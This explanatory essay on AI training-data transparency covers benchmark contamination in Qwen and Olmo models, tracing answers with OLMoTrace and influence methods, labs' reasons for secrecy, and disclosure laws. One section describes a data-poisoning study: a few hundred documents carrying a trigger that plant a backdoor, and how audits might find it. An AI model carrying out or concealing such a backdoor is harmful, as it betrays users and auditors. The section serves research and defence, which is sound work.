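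Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the MATH-500 test. They gave it the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It wrote out the rest of the question, which was about powers of 2, and correctly answered 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models came out.

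Those completions are very hard to explain unless the problems were in the training data. It is less certain that their presence there explains the gains from random rewards. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems from random numbers, so that no copy could already exist, and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it.

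Wu and colleagues are too confident when they say this rules out the idea that Qwen was simply strong enough at maths to benefit from noise. Besides being new, the long sums require less choice of method than MATH-500 problems, so a habit such as writing Python may help less. The team also had to use a different reward, which gave partial credit for near misses.

The results from the AIME school competition fit contamination better. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data ended, the substitutes for correct rewards changed the score by between -0.4 and 4.5 points. But each year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than 3 points.

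Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that part of the gain may also come from an understated starting score. Wu and colleagues similarly found that Qwen's base models scored much lower with the standard chat formatting than without it, and that much of the apparent improvement came from recovering that loss.

The question is still open. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, lists contamination, the limit on updates and the model's general strength as competing explanations, and notes that the studies used different prompts and settings. Other researchers have examined the weights. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), for example, looks at Qwen's layers to see how useless rewards might make the model retrieve stored answers.

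Alibaba could settle much of this by publishing the training data. Researchers could then search it for each MATH-500 problem and compare the gains on those they found with the gains on the rest. If random rewards helped both groups equally, memorisation could not be the main cause. Ettinger and colleagues give this confusion as a reason for releasing a reinforcement learning setup for Olmo 3. They removed overlaps between its practice problems and the earlier training data so that others could study reinforcement learning without this problem.

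### Better forecasts from better documentation

Nick Vincent, who writes about data policy, argues in *Two natural allies of a "Data Transparency" agenda* that people who forecast AI progress should want developers to document their datasets. Forecasters often plot a measure of ability against a model's release date. The best-known example comes from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Vincent points out that each model on such a chart could also have a description of its training data. If a developer had hired many expert Python programmers to write training examples, a forecaster who knew this would expect a jump in Python test scores and would be slower to treat it as evidence of progress in other areas.

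That seems plausible, and the ZebraLogic case supports it on a small scale. A forecaster who saw the score rise from 28.4% to 32.9% would have treated the rise differently after learning that half the test was in the training data. But Vincent doesn't test the claim, and the other results from Olmo 3 suggest that such forecasts would be hard. Olmo 3's data contained duplicates of every MBPP problem, yet it scored only 46.4% in the experiments before any extra training. Similar kinds of duplicates added 20 points on one benchmark and nothing on another. Knowing that relevant data exists is therefore a poor guide to a score unless one also knows how much a given amount of it helps.

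Documentation would also have to be very detailed. According to Spiesberger and colleagues' survey of developers' reports, the Qwen2.5-Math report described a filter for 13-word overlaps with benchmarks. A forecaster relying on that description would have had little reason to suspect that the model could recite half of MATH-500. To discover this from the training data, someone would have needed the text itself.

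Training data is also harder to use than dates for predicting models that don't exist yet, because forecasters don't know what data the labs will use. Documentation would be more useful for explaining past progress. If most recent gains in a field had followed purchases of specialised data, forecasters could ask how much more of it there was to buy.

Researchers could test Vincent's claim on fully open models. They would first predict each model's scores on a new benchmark from its date, size and amount of training, then add a description of its training data and measure how much the prediction errors shrank. The result would be rough because there are so few fully open models.

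### Fresh and secret tests

The main objection to demanding training data for the sake of honest scores is that if old questions leak, people can write new ones and keep them secret. The Qwen case supports this objection. Wu and colleagues found the problem without seeing Alibaba's data, using downloaded weights, a few recent tests and a program that generates arithmetic questions. Many new tests can be run without the weights.

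A fresh test is probably better than a search of the training data for comparing two models on a particular kind of task this month. It takes much less work than searching trillions of words, and it doesn't require a developer's cooperation.

But fresh questions are less useful the more they resemble what the model has practised. In the 2026 experiments on MuSR, the unseen half of the benchmark was in effect a secret test. Qwen3 8B scored 68.9% on it after training on duplicates of the other half and 59.0% without them. An examiner with only the secret questions would see two genuine scores and conclude that one model was better at solving mysteries. The examiner could not tell that the difference came from 500 practice examples, or whether it would carry over to a real police report. Many secret tests come with public sample questions or follow a known format, so developers can train on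 close imitations without seeing a secret question.

Generated tests have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems can't leak, but the code that generates them is public, so anyone can produce as many similar problems as they like for training. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on such problems, 700 at a time, and it improved steadily when the rewards were correct. A year from now, a high score might mean that a model calculates well or that its developer trained it on problems from the generator. Either way, the test would cover only long sums, because it is hard to generate problems that are both certain to be new and as varied as real work.

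Secret test questions also become less secret over time, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. Outsiders can't check secret questions for errors, so they have to trust whoever holds them. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend tests that draw new questions from a growing pool, and a control benchmark beside each one on which models score well above chance. Together these measures would catch many false gains without a data release, but finding out where a gain came from still requires the training data.

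### From Olmo to closed models

Nobody outside the labs can repeat the Olmo search on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and few developers report how far their test and training data overlap. The main reason to expect similar contamination in those models is the way labs filter their data. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model reports from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Ai2, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Every method named in the reports compares strings of text. Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check based on meaning but gives no details. Some of the surveyed reports are years old, and labs may have better filters that they haven't described.

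Closed labs also train on more text than Ai2 did, and developers increasingly rewrite existing documents to produce more training data, which deliberately creates semantic duplicates. Both practices should increase the number of duplicates, but their effect on scores is harder to predict. The experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion weights and mostly adjusted only a small set of added weights. A much larger model might already solve most of the test questions and have little to gain. A lab could also reply that it wants models to practise every common task, and that users don't care whether good performance comes from general reasoning or broad practice. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to know how a model will handle an unfamiliar problem.

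Open models can also help with closed ones indirectly, by showing whether tools for detecting contamination work. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tests such a detector on Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 because Ai2's reports state that both were trained on a particular set of maths problems. All four of its measures gave a confident result for Olmo 3, but only two did for Olmo 2. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the signs of contamination fade after more reinforcement learning, often until detection is little better than guessing. Leading labs now do a great deal of this training, so an outside check that finds no contamination is weak evidence that a closed model wasn't trained on the test.

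The Olmo figures don't justify subtracting 10 points from every closed model's score, or concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against that second conclusion because they could find the leaked puzzles only in data that Ai2 had chosen to publish, and bad publicity would give other developers another reason to keep their data private.

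## Tracing a model's answers to its training documents

The search for leaked benchmark questions in Olmo 3's training data started from known questions, but a chatbot's users more often start from an answer and want to know where it came from. Data tracing means finding the training documents that match or influenced an answer. Ai2 released a tracing tool called OLMoTrace in April 2025 and offers it to anyone who uses its public chat site. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool highlights phrases in an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data and lists the documents that contain them.

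### How OLMoTrace works

Suppose a model's whole training corpus consisted of three sentences:

- A: The old lighthouse was built in 1874 by a retired sea captain.
- B: The town hall was built in 1920.
- C: Nobody knows why the old lighthouse was built in a swamp.

A user asks when the captain built the old lighthouse, and the model replies, "The old lighthouse was built in 1920." For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token and ignores capitals and full stops.

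A search engine called infini-gram indexes the corpus before anyone asks a question. It takes the text from each word onwards and sorts these pieces alphabetically, with digits before letters. In the sorted list, "the old lighthouse was built in 1874..." comes right before "the old lighthouse was built in a swamp".

To find the longest matches, OLMoTrace looks up the answer starting from its first word, then from its second, and so on. The full answer isn't in the list, but its alphabetical place is between those two lighthouse entries. One of the two neighbouring entries always begins with the longest match, so a single lookup finds "the old lighthouse was built in". Starting from "was", OLMoTrace finds "was built in 1920" in sentence B. The other starting points produce only parts of these two phrases, so OLMoTrace drops those matches.

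Most matches in a real answer are dull, so OLMoTrace keeps the most distinctive ones. It scores each phrase by multiplying together the frequencies of its words in the corpus. A low score means that the phrase is long, has rare words in it, or both. The toy corpus has 30 words. "The", "was", "built" and "in" occur three times each, and "old" and "lighthouse" twice each, so the lighthouse phrase scores 3/30 × 2/30 × 2/30 × 3/30 × 3/30 × 3/30, or 1 in 2.25 million. "Was built in 1920" scores 1 in 30,000. OLMoTrace keeps the lowest-scoring phrases, one for every 20 tokens in the answer, rounded up. In this example, it keeps only the lighthouse phrase.

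OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase, in this case documents A and C. It ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that gives a document a higher score for sharing words with the question and answer, especially rare words. Document A ranks first because it also contains "captain".

The user reads A, sees the date 1874, and has good reason to doubt the answer. But the tool never shows B, the only sentence that contains 1920, so the user can't see where the mistake may have come from.

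For the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, the index covers all stages of training, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Each lookup takes about 40 steps, because every step halves the part of the index left to search. Liu and colleagues timed the tool on 98 conversations whose answers averaged 458 tokens, and it took 4.46 seconds per answer. GPT-4o rated the top document relevant in 63.3% of the conversations. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, which is a much easier standard to meet than having caused the answer.

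### What a match can mean

People who trace an answer may be trying to establish any of three relations between a document and the answer:

- **Text match:** the document contains some of the same words as the answer.
- **Influence:** without the document, the model would have answered differently or with a different degree of confidence.
- **Capability:** the document, usually together with many similar ones, gave the model the ability it used to answer.

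OLMoTrace shows only that a model's answer and a training document contain matching text. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat these documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

A training document that matches a model's answer may not have influenced it. If a hundred web pages give the same date for a building, removing any one of them from the training data will probably leave the answer unchanged. A model trained on trillions of words can also produce a common phrase like "was built in" without any particular page.

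A document can also influence an answer without matching it. Suppose the toy corpus had also included "Builders finished the harbour light in 1920." The model might have got its date from that sentence, but OLMoTrace would have returned the longer match in B instead. The semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data are real examples of such documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites research on factual questions in which some of the influential documents didn't state the fact. The model had learned from them what kind of answer usually fits such a question.

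Liu and colleagues still expect documents that share an answer's wording to be influential in many cases. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve ways of ranking training documents on five tasks and seven models. Some methods used shared words, while others used similarity of meaning, the model's internal states, or estimates of how each document had changed the model's weights. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately well, but methods of different kinds agreed little, and the amount of agreement varied by task. Retraining the models would have shown which rankings were right, but it was not feasible. The results still suggest that a list of matching documents is a poor substitute for an estimate of influence.

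### Estimating influence, and what it costs

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it and see whether the answer changes. For Olmo 3, that would mean repeating, for each document, a training run that Ai2 priced at \$2.75 million. Even then, one comparison might mislead, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

Researchers therefore estimate what retraining would show. A common method, the influence function, scores a document d for an answer q roughly as follows:

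influence(d, q) ≈ g(q) · H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) describes how the model's error on the document changes as each weight changes, and g(q) does the same for the answer. H adjusts for how sharply the training error curves around the current weights. A high score means the changes that help the model predict the document also help it produce the answer. Scoring every document takes so much computation that Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, instead train the model briefly towards and away from an answer, then measure which training documents it predicts better or worse. They still describe finding the most influential data as a "fundamental open problem".

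Estimates can also be badly wrong. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested them using invented facts, so the researchers knew which documents had taught the model each fact. For example, they taught a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that a made-up function always returns a certain value. An influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the relevant documents when each fact appeared in only one, but fewer than 10% when each appeared in 50. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing.

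Plain word search did well throughout, but mainly because the invented facts had distinctive names, which real facts often lack.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to a factor of 1 − p in the usual calculation, where p is the probability the model gives a token. If the model has learned a fact so well that it predicts the crucial word with a probability of 0.99, that word's effect is multiplied by 0.01, and the rest of the document outweighs it. When they removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. A method this sensitive to one term needs checking against retraining before anyone relies on it to assign blame.

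Researchers can run that check on small models. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models of 86 and 152 million weights on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The models practised multiplying and then adding, and were tested on adding and then multiplying. The researchers scored a document's effect by following it through the actual steps of training. Over a full run of the smaller model, the numbers in this calculation grew until 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Even after the researchers limited this growth, the scores barely predicted the results of retraining (a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 is perfect). Over stretches of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

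But those scores were accurate only for the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random starting point or the training settings, the new ranking of individual blocks of text was almost unrelated to the earlier one. So there may be no stable answer to which document taught a model something, even if its makers have recorded everything.

Lee and colleagues got a clearer result by deleting whole types of data. They took the larger model at the point where it solved 17 of 200 test problems and continued its training several times, leaving out a different type of arithmetic each time. Without worked examples, the model ended up solving none, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. It solved 126 without isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176" and 139 without arithmetic written as code. This is direct evidence that a type of data gave a model a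 capability, but the worked examples used the same layout as the test, so they may have taught the layout as well as the arithmetic.

### What people found when they traced answers

Willison tried OLMoTrace after asking Olmo 3 to write a conference biography of him, a request he often makes of new models. Olmo 3 generated a biography in which he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic, neither of which is true. None of the documents OLMoTrace showed him looked relevant. One matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" but was about a different man.

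His test is only one example, but the result is unsurprising given how the tool works. If no document says that Willison co-founded Cohere, the tool has no such sentence to find, and its best matches will be stock phrases from conference biographies. Tracing is therefore likely to be weakest on invented claims, which users most want explained. Ai2's announcement, which Willison quotes, says that the tool lets people see "not only what the model is doing, but why". This goes well beyond what Liu and colleagues claim in their paper about the tool.

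Programmers may want to trace generated code because a model may reproduce someone's work without its licence. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested how well OLMoTrace finds the source of code after its variables and functions are renamed. They replaced some of the names in fragments of real code with random strings, then searched 100,000 snippets for the originals. Their score is 100% if the right source always ranks first and 50% if it always ranks second. On fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 44.3%, while their own method, which compares overall similarity and then details, scored 89.6%.

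Each new name interrupts a match, so OLMoTrace can match only short pieces of code that occur in many programs. On fragments of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a changed name, it did better than the rival method, 26.1% to 10.5%. The test shows that a verbatim search can miss a copied function after very light editing. It doesn't show how often models rename things, because Gurioli and colleagues altered existing code instead of tracing code that a model had written.

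The largest use of OLMoTrace so far may be a study of moral questions, *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The study traced 26,382 English responses in which OLMo 2 reasoned about a dilemma, explained itself and gave a decision. About 3.1% of the text matched training documents. Of the matched text, 86% was in the reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model was drawing on general patterns rather than reproducing memorised moral verdicts.

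The 1% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it, so it would contain few matches even if the model copied both at the same rate. The total also depends on OLMoTrace's filter, which discards most matches. Right and wrong answers had almost the same amount of matching text, which is more useful evidence that copying doesn't explain the model's successes. But the model could also have learned a verdict from documents that worded it differently, which this method can't rule out.

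Liu and colleagues offer one case where tracing may explain an answer. OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME maths competition, and OLMoTrace found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. This makes it plausible that the model had memorised the step. But nobody tested this by removing the example and retraining the model, and the same calculation appears in many textbooks.

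The best example uses influence methods to trace a habit rather than a single answer. Matlin and colleagues describe how Zachary Coalson and others in 2025 traced the toxic language of a small, 160-million-weight model to its training data. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

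The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored individual tokens and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level, with little loss of fluency. This confirmed that those tokens were a cause of the toxicity. To run this test, the researchers needed the training data, the ability to train models, and a model small enough to train repeatedly.

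### Looking for planted backdoors

Some advocates of open training data also want it for security. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. An attacker can plant one by putting documents on the web and waiting for a lab to collect them. Ordinary tests will probably miss it because they don't include the trigger.

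*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly the same as models and their training data grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data to make it write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in its input. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

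A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, 250 made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. When the team trained existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data.

The 250-document result is for a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish, which does little harm. The team doesn't know whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents, and they didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. Their models were trained on at most 40 tokens per weight, whereas Olmo 3's larger model was trained on well over 100, so nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison a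 model trained like Olmo.

Willison argues that the finding makes open training data "an even bigger deal", because nobody outside the lab can audit the data behind other open-weight models. Even with open data, auditors might still struggle to find 250 documents among trillions of tokens. In a corpus the size of OLMo 2's, that is one document in about 13 million. Someone who picked documents at random and read one a minute without a break would need 17 years, and almost nine million documents, to have an even chance of seeing one of the 250.

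What auditors can find depends largely on what they already know. If they know the trigger, infini-gram can take just seconds to find every document that contains it. If they have only seen the model write gibberish, OLMoTrace probably won't help, since it searches for the words of the answer and the model's gibberish will differ from the gibberish it trained on. If they suspect nothing in particular, they have to look for anomalies. Software can spot pages of random tokens quite easily, but it would have far more trouble with fluent documents that teach a model to recommend a certain product or write slightly insecure code, because they would look like millions of others.

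Searching the training data and finding nothing doesn't prove that a model has no backdoors. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers taught a model to give a secret response to a prompt, though neither the prompt nor the response appeared in its training data. They warn that filtering the data may therefore not be enough to rule out backdoors.

Still, they think defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the documents first, while defenders can keep inspecting the data and the model for years afterwards. Publication strengthens this advantage by letting more people look and go back to the data when a suspicious trigger turns up. Publication is much more useful for investigating a suspected backdoor than for certifying that a model has none.

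Publication also helps attackers somewhat, because they can see which websites a lab collects and how it filters them, and plan their documents for the next version. Matlin and colleagues similarly worry that maps of which data produces which ability could guide targeted poisoning.

Auditing published data also depends on the lab having released the same data it trained on. That is a reasonable assumption when the attacker is a stranger who planted pages on the web. But if the suspect is the developer, it could leave the 250 documents out of the release, and outsiders would struggle to notice the omission without repeating the training.

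## Why labs keep training data private, and what they publish instead

Leading labs used to disclose much more about their training data. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 memo by Yacine Jernite, describes the decline. In 2019, Google let anyone rebuild the web text behind its T5 models. It published a datasheet and some statistics for PaLM in 2022, and one sentence for PaLM 2 a year later. OpenAI also came to disclose less, and by GPT-4 it disclosed nothing about pretraining.

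OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for withholding the training data, along with the model's size, hardware and training method. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more important reason at the time, and that he expected safety to matter more later.

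A lab worried about dangerous documents could withhold those and publish the rest, or at least list the harmless sources, such as cooking sites and football forums. The leading labs keep even that list private, which also suggests that safety was not their main reason for secrecy. Competition and fear of lawsuits explain it better. Hugging Face cites both, along with the work of documenting so much text.

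### Copyright and competition

A list of sources can become evidence against a lab. Meta trained its first Llama model on Books3, a collection of pirated books, and this came up in a copyright lawsuit. According to Hugging Face, Meta described Llama 2's data in one paragraph, plus a page of safety and bias analysis.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay \$1.5 billion, or about \$3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a class action by authors. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, meaning US copyright law allowed it without the authors' permission. But he left for trial the claim over the millions of books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites and kept.

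So the liability came from how Anthropic got the books, and keeping the training data private did not prevent it. A lab that acquired its data lawfully has less to fear from disclosure, though other judges may disagree about fair use. The public does not need to respect a lab's wish to hide unlawful copying.

Copyright is a better reason for withholding the text itself. Publishing a corpus means distributing copies of it, and a court that lets a lab train on a newspaper's archive may not let it give the archive away. But labs can reveal a lot without handing over the text, and Hugging Face describes several ways to do this. Google first released its C4 web corpus as a script that rebuilt it from public sources. Other developers have offered search tools that show only short extracts, or that let people check whether a piece of code was in the training data.

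Competition is a more straightforward motive. Finding a good mixture of data takes expensive experiments, and publishing the results saves rivals the cost. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version of the Swiss model, describes eight such experiments, in which the team continued training a small model on 100 billion tokens of each mixture. Average scores ranged only from 44.7% to 45.4%, but a company selling a product would still rather have its rivals pay for their own experiments. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop a Californian disclosure law, arguing that details of its datasets were trade secrets.

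Labs have a legitimate commercial interest in keeping training data from rivals, but that interest weakens with time. A lab could publish the data behind a model a few years after release, when rivals would have little to gain from it. OpenAI has not done this for GPT-4, three and a half years after its release.

### Personal information and hazardous content

A web corpus contains many people's names, addresses, illnesses and quarrels. Most of this was already public, but a downloadable corpus preserves it after the original page is gone. If someone asks a lab to delete a page about them, the lab can remove it from its own copy but not from the copies others have downloaded. The privacy objection to publishing is stronger for users' conversations with a chatbot, which were never public.

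But secrecy also creates a privacy problem. European law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, and as Hugging Face points out, they can't use that right without knowing what a developer collected. Restricted access can help with both problems. The search tool for ROOTS, a multilingual corpus, hides potentially sensitive details in the extracts it shows. People who download The Stack, a collection of code, must keep their copy up to date so that anything later removed from the collection is also removed from their copy.

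The argument for keeping training data private because some of it is hazardous depends on how much publication would help a malicious reader. Given a corpus that includes virology papers, that reader still has to find the right papers, understand them and work out what they omit. Someone with a capable model's weights can instead ask the model questions and get help when an experiment fails. Turning a general corpus into such a model takes a training run that costs millions of dollars, even at Olmo 3's size.

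Most of the text is also available elsewhere. Xu and colleagues trained Apertus 1.5 only on publicly available data. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored 56.7% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.1%. The result suggests that keeping an ordinary web corpus private wouldn't hide this knowledge, though multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of whether anyone could make a weapon.

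Publishing some specialised biological data, however, could be nearly as dangerous as publishing model weights. A table of measurements showing how thousands of mutations affect a virus's ability to infect cells may mean little to a human reader, but a model can learn from it to predict the effects of new mutations. Such models can be small and cheap to train, so the data may be the main thing an attacker lacks. Publishing expert answers about handling pathogens could be similarly dangerous if a lab had commissioned them for post-training and they existed nowhere else.

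At a February 2025 conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help AI models contribute to biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes five tiers of pathogen data, with stricter technical limits on the data most likely to give a model dangerous abilities. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, had already published their training data in 2025 without one dangerous category, viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

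These proposals cover a narrow class of data, so they give a lab a reason to remove certain files from a release, or to share them only with approved researchers, but not to hide the rest. Filtering training data to make a model safer is a separate question.

### Apertus as a test case

Apertus is the best test of whether a lab can lawfully publish everything, because its makers tried to publish their sources and also respect website owners' wishes.

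Websites use a file called robots.txt to list which pages automated collectors may copy. Most developers who consult these files apply the rules in force when the page was collected. The Apertus team instead applied the rules in force in January 2025. It checked them for the two million web domains that supplied the most text, half of them English, except those no longer online. If a site had blocked AI crawlers by then, the team removed its pages from every year back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

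*Apertus* also reports removing the 5% of documents that scored highest for toxicity in each of nine languages. About 2% of tokens were skipped when calculating the training error, which makes it harder for the model to memorize long passages. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues used no paywalled sources and excluded material licensed only for research or non-commercial use.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how removing opted-out sites from training data affects performance. They trained two models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, one with those sites and one without. Across ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained with the sites averaged 42.5% and the model trained without them averaged 42.8%.

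These tests could hardly have detected a loss from leaving out the opted-out sites. The second model's lead comes entirely from one test, and on several others both models were close to guessing. The team found clearer differences elsewhere, with the model without the opted-out sites doing worse at facts from tables and lists and at rejecting false statements written to deceive. In another experiment, the team added opted-out medical sites near the end of a much longer training run. The score on PubMedQA, a set of questions from biomedical research, rose from 61.4% to 63.0%.

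Removing 1,158 news publishers entirely had almost no effect on performance, probably because other websites repeat the news. That repetition also makes it harder for publishers to keep their text out of training data. After the filtering, 0.267% of documents still shared a long verbatim passage with the New York Times, down from 0.354%, largely because other sites had republished its articles.

So respecting opt-outs seems to reduce a small model's general performance very little and its performance in medicine somewhat. Fan and colleagues could not test whether large models lose more. They also did not compare Apertus's data with the books, licensed archives and private conversations that a commercial lab might have, so it remains unknown how much performance a lab would lose by using only data it can openly list. EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus 1.5*, quotes project co-lead Imanol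 Schlag as saying that Apertus isn't meant to compete with private companies' most advanced models.

The precautions also have gaps. The team treated a site without a robots.txt file as usable, although its owner may never have heard of AI crawlers. To protect privacy, it masked email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with simple pattern matching, which would not mask a name next to a diagnosis. For some image datasets, the records included only the address of the server hosting each picture, so nobody could check whether the owner of the original page had opted out. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their practices are legally sufficient.

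Apertus's openness also depends on other people's datasets staying online. If a lawsuit forced a provider to withdraw one, Apertus would become less open even though its developers had changed nothing.

The larger dispute is whether AI developers should be allowed to use a work if its rights holder hasn't objected. A Swiss parliamentary motion from December 2024 would have required developers to get rights holders' explicit consent. According to the law firm Schellenberg Wittmer, it would also have barred providers of public AI systems from relying on copyright exceptions such as the one for scientific research. Schlag told Swissinfo that this amounted to banning the use of the internet. After scientists protested, parliament dropped the consent requirement, and Digital Policy Alert records that the upper house adopted the amended motion in December 2025. The government was due to present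 a draft law in 2026. ProLitteris, a Swiss society that collects royalties for authors and publishers, still wants the law to require consent.

The Dutch project GPT-NL takes a stricter approach. According to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, it avoids text crawled from the open web, and even Wikipedia, and licenses material directly from rights holders, including most major Dutch news outlets. But a publisher that licenses its archive for training is unlikely to let the developer give the archive away, so a lab that asks everyone's permission may be unable to publish its data. Apertus can point to public data partly because it didn't ask rights holders for permission.

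### Descriptions in place of data

Most labs that disclose anything about their data publish a description of it. Three standards set out what the description should contain.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, developers must describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. They must also say where to get any datasets that others can download or buy, but they do not have to release the data themselves. This lets a hospital call a model trained on patient records open source. But a skilled person can't build the equivalent model without the records, so it is hard to test whether the description is detailed enough.

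The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The duty took effect for new models in August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template covers public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data (text or other material generated by a model). Developers must name the large public datasets they used. They must also list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content collected, though this rule is lighter for small companies. They can give the total amount of text as a broad range, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

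California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data, including where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, and whether they include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. xAI is challenging the law.

Both laws are better suited to protecting rights than to understanding capabilities. A publisher can look for its own domain in a European summary and complain if it is listed, but researchers can't tell from a list of domains whether a model was trained on a maths test later used to evaluate it.

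### What a summary says about capabilities

For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues publish a summary using the European template and a more detailed technical report, which also gives each text dataset's share of the training mixture. Mathematics and code made up about 15% of the text in the first two stages of the additional pretraining. In the third, their share rose to about 41%, and the team added a collection of Swiss court decisions. A reader could reasonably expect the model to have improved at mathematics and programming and to know something about Swiss law, but couldn't tell from the percentages how much it had improved.

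The description of the post-training data supports a more specific prediction. None of the worked examples shows the model both reasoning at length and calling a tool, such as a search engine, and the team left tool-use tasks out of reinforcement learning. A reader might have guessed from this that the model would have trouble combining the two, and it does. When users force it to reason first, it makes no tool calls. The European template doesn't require this kind of detail.

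Even this description can't establish whether test problems in the training data inflated a particular score. With its reasoning mode on, the smaller Apertus 1.5 scores 71.4% on MATH-500, the test that Qwen models could partly reproduce from memory. To check whether the training data included those problems, a researcher would have to search the datasets themselves, which are public.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 says the training data included public information from the internet, information obtained through partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. That description would fit almost any commercial chatbot, and it doesn't help a reader predict whether the model will be better at chemistry or at law.

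### Open-washing

Open-washing means claiming credit for openness without allowing real scrutiny. It can bring a company legal benefits as well as good publicity, because the AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its documentation requirements, though not from the training summary.

The European Open Source AI Index, supported by the Dutch Research Council, tries to make such claims checkable by grading models part by part. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) explains how the Index grades data. The Index grades pretraining and post-training data separately, since developers often publish only the post-training data, and it distinguishes four kinds of disclosure. The table gives the main use Blankvoort sees for each kind and what each could reveal about leaked test questions.

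| What the developer publishes | Main use | Could it reveal leaked test questions? |
|---|---|---|
| List of sources | checking rights | only if the list names the test or a dataset known to contain it |
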